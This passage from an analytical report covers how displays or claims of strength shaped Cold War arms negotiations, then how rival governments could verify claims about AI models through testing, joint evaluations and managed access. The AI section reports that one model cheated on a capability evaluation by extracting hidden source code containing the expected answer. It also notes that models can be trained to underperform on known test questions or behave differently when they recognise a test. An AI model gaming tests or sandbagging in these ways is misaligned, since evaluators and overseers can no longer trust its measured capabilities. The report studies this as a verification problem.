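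Both sides made concessions in the agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972. One treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites with no more than 100 interceptors each, so the United States gave up a nationwide system it had started to plan. An interim agreement froze launcher numbers for five years, holding the Soviet Union to about 1,600 ICBM launchers, including those under construction, and the United States to fewer. The United States could accept this because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and had begun to fit its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets.

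The best evidence that parity mattered is that Moscow rejected a freeze on strategic weapons when President Johnson proposed one in January 1964, while the United States was far ahead. A freeze then would have kept the Soviet Union permanently inferior. Eight years later, a freeze confirmed its status as an equal and gave the Americans the end to the Soviet build-up that they wanted. Bargaining theory predicts this behaviour from a rising state.

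Verification had also become easier. Johnson's freeze would have required inspections, which Moscow regarded as legalized spying. By 1972 each side could count the other's launchers from space, and both agreed not to interfere with the satellites. Without them, the two sides might have been too suspicious of each other to sign anything, even at parity.

Cost is another explanation, and it works better for missile defence than for offensive missiles. Interceptors were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads. But the CIA admitted that it had underrated Soviet willingness to make sacrifices, which is a reason to doubt that expense alone stopped Moscow on offensive missiles.

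Nixon also faced opposition in Congress. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on his missile-defence system, and only the vice president's vote saved it. He was therefore offering to limit something he might have lost anyway. He also wanted a summit before the 1972 election. Brezhnev was worried about China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969, and Nixon visited Beijing three months before he came to Moscow. Any of these pressures could help to explain why an agreement came in 1972 rather than in 1970 or 1975, since parity alone cannot explain the timing.

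Some supporters of missile defence drew the opposite lesson, that American strength had led the Soviets to negotiate. In June 1968, three days after the Senate voted to fund an earlier version of the system, Gromyko announced that Moscow was ready for talks. The timing is suggestive, but the two governments had been discussing such talks for more than a year, and three days is very little time for Soviet leaders to change their minds. If the supporters are right, the threat of a future American advantage made the Soviets willing to talk, but the two sides did not agree on terms until 1972.

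### What the three cases support

The record mostly supports the view that an advantage changes negotiators' confidence much faster than it changes the terms they get. Truman's confidence rose in an afternoon. The Soviets may have made concessions afterward on reparations and the Bulgarian election, but these were small and have other explanations. They conceded nothing on the larger questions of Eastern Europe and atomic control. Gilpatric's speech is also a weak example of a successful demand. The largest mutual concessions came in 1972, when neither side had much of a lead to reveal.

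This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some concessions leave no record. A state that sees its rival is stronger may simply decide not to make a demand. Stalin might have pressed harder for a share in the occupation of Japan, and Khrushchev harder on Berlin, if the United States had been weaker.

These cases are also a biased sample, because historians write about Potsdam, Berlin and Cuba for their drama and would pay less attention to a disclosure that led quietly to a compromise. The archives are uneven too. Stimson recorded Truman's feelings almost as they happened, but Stalin's reasoning about the bomb must be inferred mainly from his behavior and from cables about other things.

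The three cases are also not independent. They involve the same two countries, and the refusals of 1945 and 1946 helped start the arms race that the later agreements limited. American superiority in 1961 was one reason the Soviet Union built the missiles that made it an equal by 1972. A study of only the months after each disclosure would miss the rival's effort to catch up, which was the longest-lasting response.

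## Historical cases in which the result was false, disputed or could not be checked

Governments have bargained over accurate findings, such as that the atomic bomb worked and that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles in 1961. But they have also bargained over strength that a rival had partly staged or that honest scientists had measured badly. Most of the truth about the four cases below came out later, so readers can compare what each side believed with what it should have believed.

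### A French general in Berlin, 1938

In the summer of 1938 Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia, which France had promised to defend. *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet* (Phillips, 2018) says Germany publicised its army manoeuvres to show France and Britain that it was ready to invade. General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, was one of the most important foreign visitors and came on a long-standing invitation. *General Vuillemin arrived in Berlin* (NIOD, 1938), a press photograph in a Dutch war archive, shows General Milch of the German air force greeting him on 16 August, before a tour of air bases and factories.

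Some of what Germany could show was real. The Spectator's *The German Transatlantic Flight* (1938), which welcomed Vuillemin's friendly reception, also reported that an ordinary German airliner with extra fuel tanks had just flown from Berlin to New York in 25 hours. But parts of the tour were staged. As histories of the visit usually tell it, Vuillemin was travelling in a slow aircraft when a new fighter, the Heinkel He 100, flew past at full speed. Milch then asked a colleague how soon mass production would begin, and the colleague replied that a second production line was ready and a third would follow within two weeks. Heinkel actually built only about two dozen He 100s, and the German air force never adopted the aircraft.

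Vuillemin could see that the fighter was fast, but he could not tell whether Germany had three of them or a thousand. According to Phillips, he warned Paris that in a war with Germany the French air force would last little more than a week. MILAVIA's *French Air Force before WW2* adds that he repeated the warning in a letter to the prime minister, Édouard Daladier, who took it with him to Munich. Britain and France agreed there at the end of September to let Germany take the Czech borderlands.

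The tour's role in this is easy to overstate, because it confirmed a belief Vuillemin already held. In March 1938 he had told France's defence committee that war would wipe out his air force within a fortnight, a fear that was partly correct, since France had very few modern aircraft. MILAVIA, a military-aviation website, dates the tour to that spring and describes Plan V, the French decision in March to spend heavily on aircraft, as a product of Vuillemin's fears. The tour took place five months after Plan V.

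France also had other reasons to give way. Britain did not want to fight, the French army had planned for defence and had no easy way to help the Czechs, and many voters remembered the last war. But air power did matter. In August 1939, when France was again deciding whether to fight, its air minister told colleagues that the state of the air force need no longer weigh on the government's decisions as it had in 1938. Vuillemin's tour probably added slightly to a worry about French air power that was already large and mostly justified.

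The German air force had a lead, but its ability to use that lead was exaggerated. In September 1938 the German general responsible for planning an air war against Britain advised that he could not win one with the aircraft he had. The British and French governments did not know this, and historians read his advice only after the war.

### Soviet bombers and missiles, 1955–61

American officials also misjudged a Soviet air display, although they had begun with a careful count. Moscow cancelled its 1955 May Day fly-past because of bad weather, but observers had already watched the rehearsals. The CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council, used photographs of the rehearsals to confirm at least 13 Soviet heavy jet bombers.

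At an air show in July, Soviet bombers flew past the reviewing stand, turned round out of sight and flew past again. In the usual version, ten Bison bombers flew past and then returned with eight more, so observers counted 28 aircraft instead of 18. But Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten bombers of two types passing six times. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet government meant to deceive anyone.

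Most of the CIA's error came from assumptions about how fast Soviet factories, which nobody could inspect, would work, rather than from double counting. According to MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison*, a page on an aviation company's website, the CIA projected 800 Bisons by 1960 after observers counted about 28 in the air. Soviet factories eventually built about 93. The observers had overcounted by a little more than half, while the projection was more than eight times too high.

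The display helped people who already wanted more American bombers. Arms Control Wonk traces warnings of a "bomber gap" to 1948, when a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable. The campaign for more bombers intensified after the 1955 show, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The American bomber fleet later peaked at over 2,500 aircraft.

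Better evidence arrived just too late to affect that vote. General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, visited Moscow as a guest in June 1956, much as Vuillemin had visited Berlin. Time's *What Red Airpower* reported a conviction that American intelligence had consistently overrated Soviet air power, though it also judged the engines of the Bear, another Soviet bomber, to be better than any comparable American ones. That summer the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, made five flights over the Soviet Union. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* recounts that analysts finished their first study of the photographs at the end of August and found that the Air Force had been wrong to claim the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. But the flights were secret, so Eisenhower could not show the pictures to Congress or the public.

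#### From Sputnik to the missile gap

The belief in a Soviet missile lead also began with a real achievement. In October 1957, six weeks after first testing an intercontinental missile, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear its signal. Eisenhower said that the Soviets had merely "put one small ball in the air", and according to Arms Control Wonk, his popularity plummeted.

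Sputnik showed that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but not how many they could build. In January 1959 Khrushchev announced that intercontinental missiles were in serial production, and that November he said that a single factory had turned out 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. U-2 flights were rare and covered only part of the country, so American analysts again had to estimate what Soviet factories could produce. Satellite evidence corrected their estimates in 1961, after Kennedy had won an election in which he accused Eisenhower's party of letting the Soviets get ahead.

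In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. They kept their troops there, but within a year he had obtained a foreign ministers' conference and an invitation to the United States, probably partly because his boasts had made the West fear Soviet missiles. In the longer term the boasts hurt him by helping to start an American missile build-up, which continued even after Gilpatric had announced that Washington knew they were false, and which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

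### The seismic data of 1959

The nuclear test ban talks are the closest precedent for one side presenting its own technical results in a negotiation. Nobody seems to have lied. The Americans presented data they believed, the Soviets refused to look at it, and the American conclusions later proved badly wrong.

The difficult part of a test ban was detecting underground tests, because an underground explosion sends out seismic waves much like those of an earthquake. In July and August 1958 scientists met in Geneva to find a way to tell the two apart. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes this as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The scientists relied on the first movement of the ground, which should be upward at every distant station after an explosion but downward at some of them after an earthquake.

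They recommended a network of 160 to 170 stations on land, which they expected to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT). Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that this recommendation was based on very little data. Only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had taken place by then, a 1.7-kiloton American test called RAINIER.

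#### New data and a refusal

In October 1958 the United States exploded several more nuclear devices under the Nevada desert in the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, about the results. Earthquakes as strong as an explosion of a given size seemed to be 10 to 15 times as common as the experts had thought, and the first movement of the ground was harder to read. Wadsworth said that the agreed network could therefore identify 90% of events only down to about 20 kilotons, and that keeping the 5-kiloton limit would take far more stations.

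Two later estimates also suggested that nuclear tests would be hard to monitor. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, while the experts had estimated between 20 and 100. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a state could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding its bomb in a large underground cavity.

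The Soviets refused to consider the Hardtack data because the seismometers were not the type the experts had specified. The Americans replied that their instruments had performed better than the specified ones in a study of small chemical explosions, but this did not help because it was another American result. The Soviet Union had not yet carried out an underground nuclear explosion, so it had nothing to compare with the Nevada figures.

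Both sides had a stake in the answer. More stations and inspections would bring more foreigners into the Soviet Union, which Moscow saw as an opportunity for spying. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the bombs, doubted that a ban was wise. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), the United States dropped its demand to link a test ban to wider disarmament only when the seismic data had raised serious new obstacles. A suspicious Soviet official could easily have seen this as swapping one excuse for another. But the president's science advisers, who on balance favoured a ban, also took the data seriously and issued a statement on it the same day, which makes deliberate invention unlikely.

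The data changed the American position despite the Soviet refusal. In April 1959 Eisenhower, who still wanted an agreement, proposed banning only tests in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev rejected this because it would have left the United States free to test underground and in space.

#### What reopened the discussion

The seismic argument made no progress until the autumn. Meanwhile, an American panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner had suggested ways to improve the network. Each station could use 100 seismometers instead of 10, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. The panel also thought that a cavity would weaken the signal only about tenfold. Its report meant that spending more on the network might solve the problem that the new data had raised for the treaty.

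That summer the Soviets also agreed to a technical working group on tests in space and at high altitude, which accepted nearly all the American proposals. Khrushchev visited the United States in September. Soon after the negotiators returned to Geneva in late October, Tsarapkin proposed a second working group to examine the seismic data. Richards and Zavales do not explain why he changed his mind. The first group may have shown that such meetings were harmless, and Eisenhower's April offer had shown that refusing to discuss the data would not get Moscow the full ban it wanted.

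In the second group the Soviets repeated their complaint about the instruments, but they also made better objections. Only two of the eight Hardtack explosions had produced enough data to assess the network, and fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded those two were calibrated to measure their strength. The Soviets also wanted to leave out readings from the shadow zone, between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the source, where seismic waves are weak. The Americans had included these readings in their average, which made the explosions look weaker. Since weak earthquakes are more common than strong ones, this increased the number of earthquakes that could hide a test.

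The cavity theory caused more offence. The physicist Hans Bethe, who presented it with Latter, recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because it implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several meetings the Russians accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The group could not agree on a joint statement. It issued a short list of agreed improvements to the network, and each of the three delegations attached its own view of the remaining questions.

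#### A threshold that neither side understood

Even so, both governments changed their positions. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which its scientists thought they could monitor. In March Tsarapkin accepted this threshold, provided that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests.

Magnitude measures the strength of the seismic signal, and the relation between magnitude (m) and explosive yield in kilotons (Y) depends on the rock. American experts at the time used roughly m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, with the logarithm to base 10. Setting m to 4.75 gives a log Y of 1.275 and therefore a yield of about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave very different answers:

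| Relation | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American formula in use around 1960: m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published in 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, published in 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | about 2.5 kilotons |

The proposed threshold would therefore have restricted Soviet tests at that site much more tightly than American tests in Nevada, and neither side knew it. An early clue came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT in Central Asia and reported a signal as strong as that of a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Latter refused to accept the report because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales think it was about right.

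#### When better data came in

In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and the threshold proposal lapsed. American research continued, and by 1962 seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 from 600 a year to 170. The United States, which had asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, lowered its demand to 8 to 10. Khrushchev would accept only two or three. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, and over the next three decades states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

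In his 1959 testimony, Romney expected between 100 and 500 confusing earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was approximately zero. Richards and Zavales believe that the low opinion of seismology did much to prevent a complete test ban. Jacobson and Stein put more weight on politics, since powerful groups in Moscow wanted to protect Soviet secrecy and others in Washington wanted to go on testing. The course of the negotiations supports both views. American demands rose when the data looked bad and fell when it improved, which suggests that the data mattered, but Moscow made no comparable change when the data improved.

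### The Homing Overlay Experiment, 1984

In June 1984 an American interceptor rocket found a dummy warhead high over the Pacific and destroyed it by flying into it. Earlier interceptors had needed nuclear warheads because they could not aim so precisely. This was the fourth and last flight of the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment, after three failures. The year before, President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from missiles, so the hit looked like early evidence that such a shield could work.

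Nine years later the New York Times, citing four unnamed former Reagan officials, reported that the Pentagon had rigged the test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the officials claimed that the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response. The Independent reported that they also alleged the two missiles had carried hidden radio beacons to make sure they met. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* (1993), a retired general who had commanded the Army's missile-defence work insisted that the hit was genuine. Aviation Week (1993) reported that Army officials denied any rigging but admitted that people could misinterpret some of their actions.

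Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Pentagon did have a deception plan, meant to make near misses look like hits and so influence Soviet views of American missile defence. The plan was in place for the first two flights but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. The hit on the fourth flight was real. The interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor, without a beacon, and the collision had destroyed the target without help from an explosive charge. But the Pentagon had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, and had not told Congress about this or the deception plan.

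GAO could settle the matter because it had access to the test data and the Army's records, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1984. Even if the Soviet Union had watched the collision, it could not have told whether the Army had made the target easier to find. If it had discovered the deception plan, it would have had good reason to dismiss the one true result.

#### Whether it moved Moscow

The best evidence on the Soviet reaction comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* uses them to trace Soviet decisions. When arms talks resumed after a break in 1983–84, the Soviet Union had not significantly changed its negotiating positions. It wanted limits on space weapons because it thought missile cuts were impossible without them, and this argument did not depend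 on how well any particular test had gone.

Moscow did respond directly to American tests of an air-launched anti-satellite missile. The United States tested the missile twice in 1984, and two weeks after the second test Moscow decided to develop a similar weapon. In July 1985 it approved a much larger programme of research on missile defence and space weapons. Podvig finds that the Soviet defence industry was using Reagan's plan to get money for its own projects, many of which were years old. There is no sign that these decisions were a response to the Homing Overlay hit in particular, so the claim that this deception cost Moscow tens of billions looks doubtful.

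SDI as a whole did affect the talks, mostly by making them harder. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet leaders offered large cuts in offensive weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit missile defence. They then asked their own experts how to defeat such a defence. By July 1987 the experts had listed fairly cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, faster-burning rockets and weapons against satellites. Later that year Moscow stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Podvig thinks confidence in these countermeasures was an important reason it could do so.

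After Reykjavik, Soviet leaders also held back a demonstration of their own. They cancelled most of the experiments on a spacecraft designed to test parts of a laser weapon, probably because the experiments would have undermined the Soviet case against weapons in space. The spacecraft was launched in 1987 but failed to reach orbit.

Not everyone accepts such a small role for SDI. Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he has always felt it played some part in ending the Cold War. He also describes a good deal of disinformation and misunderstanding around the Reykjavik summit. Podvig (2013), by contrast, calls SDI counterproductive as a bargaining chip, partly because it prompted the Soviet Union to design new missiles that could get past it.

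### Comparing belief, disbelief and uncertainty

False displays of strength worked best when the other side believed them and had no time to respond. France could not build an air force in the six weeks between Vuillemin's tour and Munich. The United States had years to respond to Khrushchev's claims, and by the time they were shown to be false, it was further ahead than it would have been without them. Exaggerating its capability may therefore help a state in a short crisis, but over a long rivalry it probably leads the rival to build up its own.

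In 1959 the Soviets avoided a wrong conclusion by disbelieving the American result, but this was partly luck, because they objected mainly to the type of seismometer and the serious errors were elsewhere. The result still affected them, because Eisenhower and his advisers believed their own data and changed their offer. The side that ran the test was the first to change its position, whereas bargaining models tend to treat a test as new information for the rival.

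When the evidence was uncertain, officials mostly reached the conclusion that suited them. The US Air Force argued for more bombers, opponents of a test ban argued for continued testing, and the Soviet defence industry argued for funding old projects. New evidence weakened these arguments only when policymakers trusted its source and received it in time. Policymakers trusted the U-2 photographs in 1956, but the photographs arrived after Congress had voted.

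All four errors were eventually discovered, which makes these cases unusual. Historians would mistake a bluff that nobody exposed for real strength, so the historical record probably understates how often bluffing works.

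## What an AI test result proves to a rival who did not run it

The Soviet negotiators of 1959 could not repeat the measurements of the Nevada explosions, so they had to decide whether to trust American instruments. A government that reads about a rival's AI model often faces the same decision. It also has to consider that careful, honest testers can get very different scores from the same model on the same test.

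### One model, several scores

In June, METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

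METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly the same as Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust.

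How to count a copied answer depends partly on what a negotiator wants to know. A model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can do the programming task, but it has shown some ability to get at files it is not supposed to see. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. Anyone who relies on that conclusion is therefore also relying to some extent on OpenAI.

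The test software made a similar difference to the results of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on turn-based games that come without instructions. A model plays them through a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

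| Reasoning effort | Score with standard harness | Score with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score on the standard harness by 34 percentage points. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, so a government that wants to measure the gap between two countries' AI capabilities should probably look at the 62.7% score. The 99.9% score is more useful for judging what the rival's model can do in practice.

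People readily confuse a model's capability with the effect of its harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. On the same harness, Astra's lead shrinks from 92 points to 55, so some of the apparent leap between the models came from elicitation. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how the same kind of features affected GPT-5.6 Sol.

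A model may also score high because it has seen the questions before. Benchmark questions leak onto the internet, and developers train models on internet text, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Private questions, like those in CAISI's PortBench or the games behind ARC Prize's main scores, reduce this risk. But they also make the score harder for a rival to check, because the rival cannot inspect the questions or run the test again.

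Private questions also protect against scores that are too low. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knows the questions could train its model to do badly on them. A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test.

### Who can run the test again

When CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about V4 Pro, anyone with enough computing power could download the model and repeat the public benchmarks. Outsiders could not repeat METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it relied on what OpenAI provided. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to its harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

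A rival with access to the public version of a model can still partly check a reported result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests repeating a test through the developer's public interface to see whether the public model performs much like the one in the report. Similar results would confirm that the public model is about as capable as reported, but would not show what it can do without safeguards. A rival cannot run this check on the most restricted models and has to rely on reports such as UK AISI's on Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

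Even an outside tester may depend on the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. METR understood that the team was checking for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An analyst in Beijing would have to take METR's word that nothing important was missing, and would have no way of knowing about evaluations that were never published.

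When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, others can test its claims about what the model can do. The company can hardly exaggerate for long, and its true claims become credible once tested. An American claim about a restricted model may be just as true, but Beijing cannot easily tell it from an exaggeration, so the United States could have the stronger model and still gain little from it in a negotiation.

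### What an unverified claim is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the source's reliability matters. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A has a certain capability, such as a model that can break into most of B's power stations. A then announces that it has the capability. B believes that A would always announce this if it were true, but would also announce it half the time if it were false.

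In 100 such situations, A has the capability in 30 and announces it every time. In the other 70, it makes 35 false announcements. So 30 of the 65 announcements are true, and B's belief that A has the capability should rise from 30% to 46%. If A lied in only 5% of the 70 situations where it lacks the capability, there would be 3.5 false announcements, and B's belief should rise to 30/33.5, or 90%.

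The earlier example of two states dividing 100 units shows how beliefs translate into concessions. Each side loses 10 units in a contest, whoever wins, so B will give A at most 100p + 10, where p is A's chance of winning. Suppose the capability raises p from 0.5 to 0.7.

| What B has heard | B's belief that A has the capability | B's estimate of p | Most B gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 0.56 | 66 |
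| A claim from a source with a 50% false-claim rate | 46% | 0.59 | 69 |
| A claim from a source with a 5% false-claim rate | 90% | 0.68 | 78 |
| Proof | 100% | 0.70 | 80 |

The doubtful claim raises B's maximum concession by about 3 units, and the more reliable claim raises it by about 12, although A's model is the same in both cases. A deal is possible in every row because A needs only 60 even if it has the capability. The announcement changes how much more than 60 A can hope to get.

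A second tester helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first tester's. If another source with a 50% false-claim rate confirmed the doubtful claim, 17.5 false cases would remain beside the 30 true ones, and B's belief would rise to 63%. But if both sources had used the same figures from A's developer, the confirmation might add almost nothing.

In principle, B should also learn from A's silence. If A would always announce a real capability, silence means that A lacks it, and B's limit falls to 60. But states have reasons to hide what they can do, as Slantchev shows, and as Green and Long also show. If A would announce a real capability half the time and make a false claim 5% of the time, silence would lower B's belief only from 30% to 18%.

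The false-claim rate includes honest mistakes, so B may doubt a result without thinking that anyone lied. A tester that counted a model's cheating as success could sincerely report a capability the model did not have. B has little evidence for estimating this rate, because governments have tested frontier models for only a few years and nobody has a long record of which findings proved correct. A good reputation also makes a false claim more tempting, since A gains 12 units from a lie that B is inclined to believe and only 3 from one that B is not inclined to believe.

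### The price of proof

A could remove the doubt by letting B's testers use the model, but the testers might also learn where it fails, find ways around its safeguards or collect its answers to train their own model.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses the same problem for weapons. In its model, one state agrees not to arm in return for concessions, and the other monitors it. Monitoring must make cheating visible enough that the promised concessions outweigh the expected gain from a secret build-up. It must also keep enough hidden that the monitoring state does not prefer to use what it learns in an attack or an arms race.

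Sometimes no level of monitoring can both deter cheating and keep the inspected state safe. Suppose inspectors need at least a 70% chance of catching a secret programme to deter it, but any access that gives them more than a 50% chance would also reveal which bases are easiest to destroy. The inspecting state would then need more access than the inspected state could safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could have as much access as they needed.

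Coe and Vaynman describe Iraq as a state that could not prove its weakness. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that the programmes had ended for good, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. By contrast, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships between the world wars, because they could count them through ordinary spying.

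Researchers disagree about how severe the trade-off would be for AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that it depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman conclude that control of AI in general is unlikely to work. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, since a project to build it would stand out from most civilian AI, and a state could keep the computers that train it apart from those that run military systems.

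Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more cautious. Even when a data centre is easy to find, one cluster of chips inside it may serve a commercial product, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once, so inspectors who check how the owner uses the cluster may learn about all three. Daley also doubts that better monitoring technology will solve the problem. AI that can detect a forbidden training run in a set of records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. The inspected state has to worry about what future systems will find in the same data, so it may hand over less.

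Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept, and technical experts cannot make that decision for them. Daley notes that in early 1963 neither Moscow nor Washington based its figure for yearly inspections under a test ban on seismology.

### Strength is easier to prove than restraint

The inspectors Coe and Vaynman describe are trying to confirm that something does not exist. AI tests are badly suited to this because, although a success shows that a state can do at least that much, a poor score does not rule out that it can do more.

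A state could even prove its strength without giving anyone access to its model. B could choose some software, and A could use its model to search it for flaws and send B the findings. B would still not know whether human experts had helped, but it would have seen a result on a problem that A could not have prepared for.

A state has no equally simple way to prove that it has stopped at an agreed level. Intelligence services could look for signs that the state is running far better models than the one it submitted for testing, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that two important uses of such models, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also warns that checks on publicly available AI would miss secret deployments, such as a large operation for cyber attacks or disinformation.

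### Neutral testers and joint tests

Governments could at least agree on who runs the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says that independent evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, and able to run a test, repeat it and keep working over time. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not meet these requirements, because OpenAI supplied the model and could have blocked some of the conclusions. An evaluator in a neutral country would have the same difficulty with any restricted model. Still, this kind of testing already happens, and the developer's main secrets stay with people who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

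Beijing might not see an American organisation as neutral, even if its work is good. Daley proposes a panel, trusted by both sides, that would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. No such panel exists for AI, and he concedes that it would achieve little if the two governments did not trust it to handle their information.

Joint tests are further along, but so far they have mostly been among friendly countries. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise by institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. The aim was to improve testing methods rather than rank models. Neither the United States nor China took part.

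A state can also take part in a joint test without controlling it. Adan and colleagues looked at three of these exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but the published record does not show that it ran any models. Canada, a much richer country, had a similar role, and both countries may have preferred this arrangement. But a state that distrusted the lead institute would gain little from writing some of the questions, because it would still have to accept that institute's account of the answers.

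Rivals have run joint tests before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Joint measurement was a direct way to settle the kind of dispute over instruments and local rock that had held up the 1959 talks. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

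Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the safer research subjects for rivals to share. Tests of a model's knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are riskier to share, because the questions themselves may contain secrets. The United States and China could begin by testing open-weight models. This would expose no restricted weights and would show whether their testers get the same scores from the same files.

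### Managed access

Under managed access, a developer lets outsiders test a model within agreed limits and keeps control of the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which international inspectors watch the developer's staff run the tests. This needs no new hardware, but inspectors who see enough to be sure that the staff are testing the right model may also learn how the developer built it.

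The two sides could instead run the tests in a data centre that both trust not to leak information. That would protect the model and the questions, and testers could do more than ask the model fixed questions. For instance, they could train it further to see what it might become capable of. However, they would still have to confirm that the developer had delivered the right model, and a data centre that both Washington and Beijing trusted would take years to prepare.

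### Proof by hardware or mathematics

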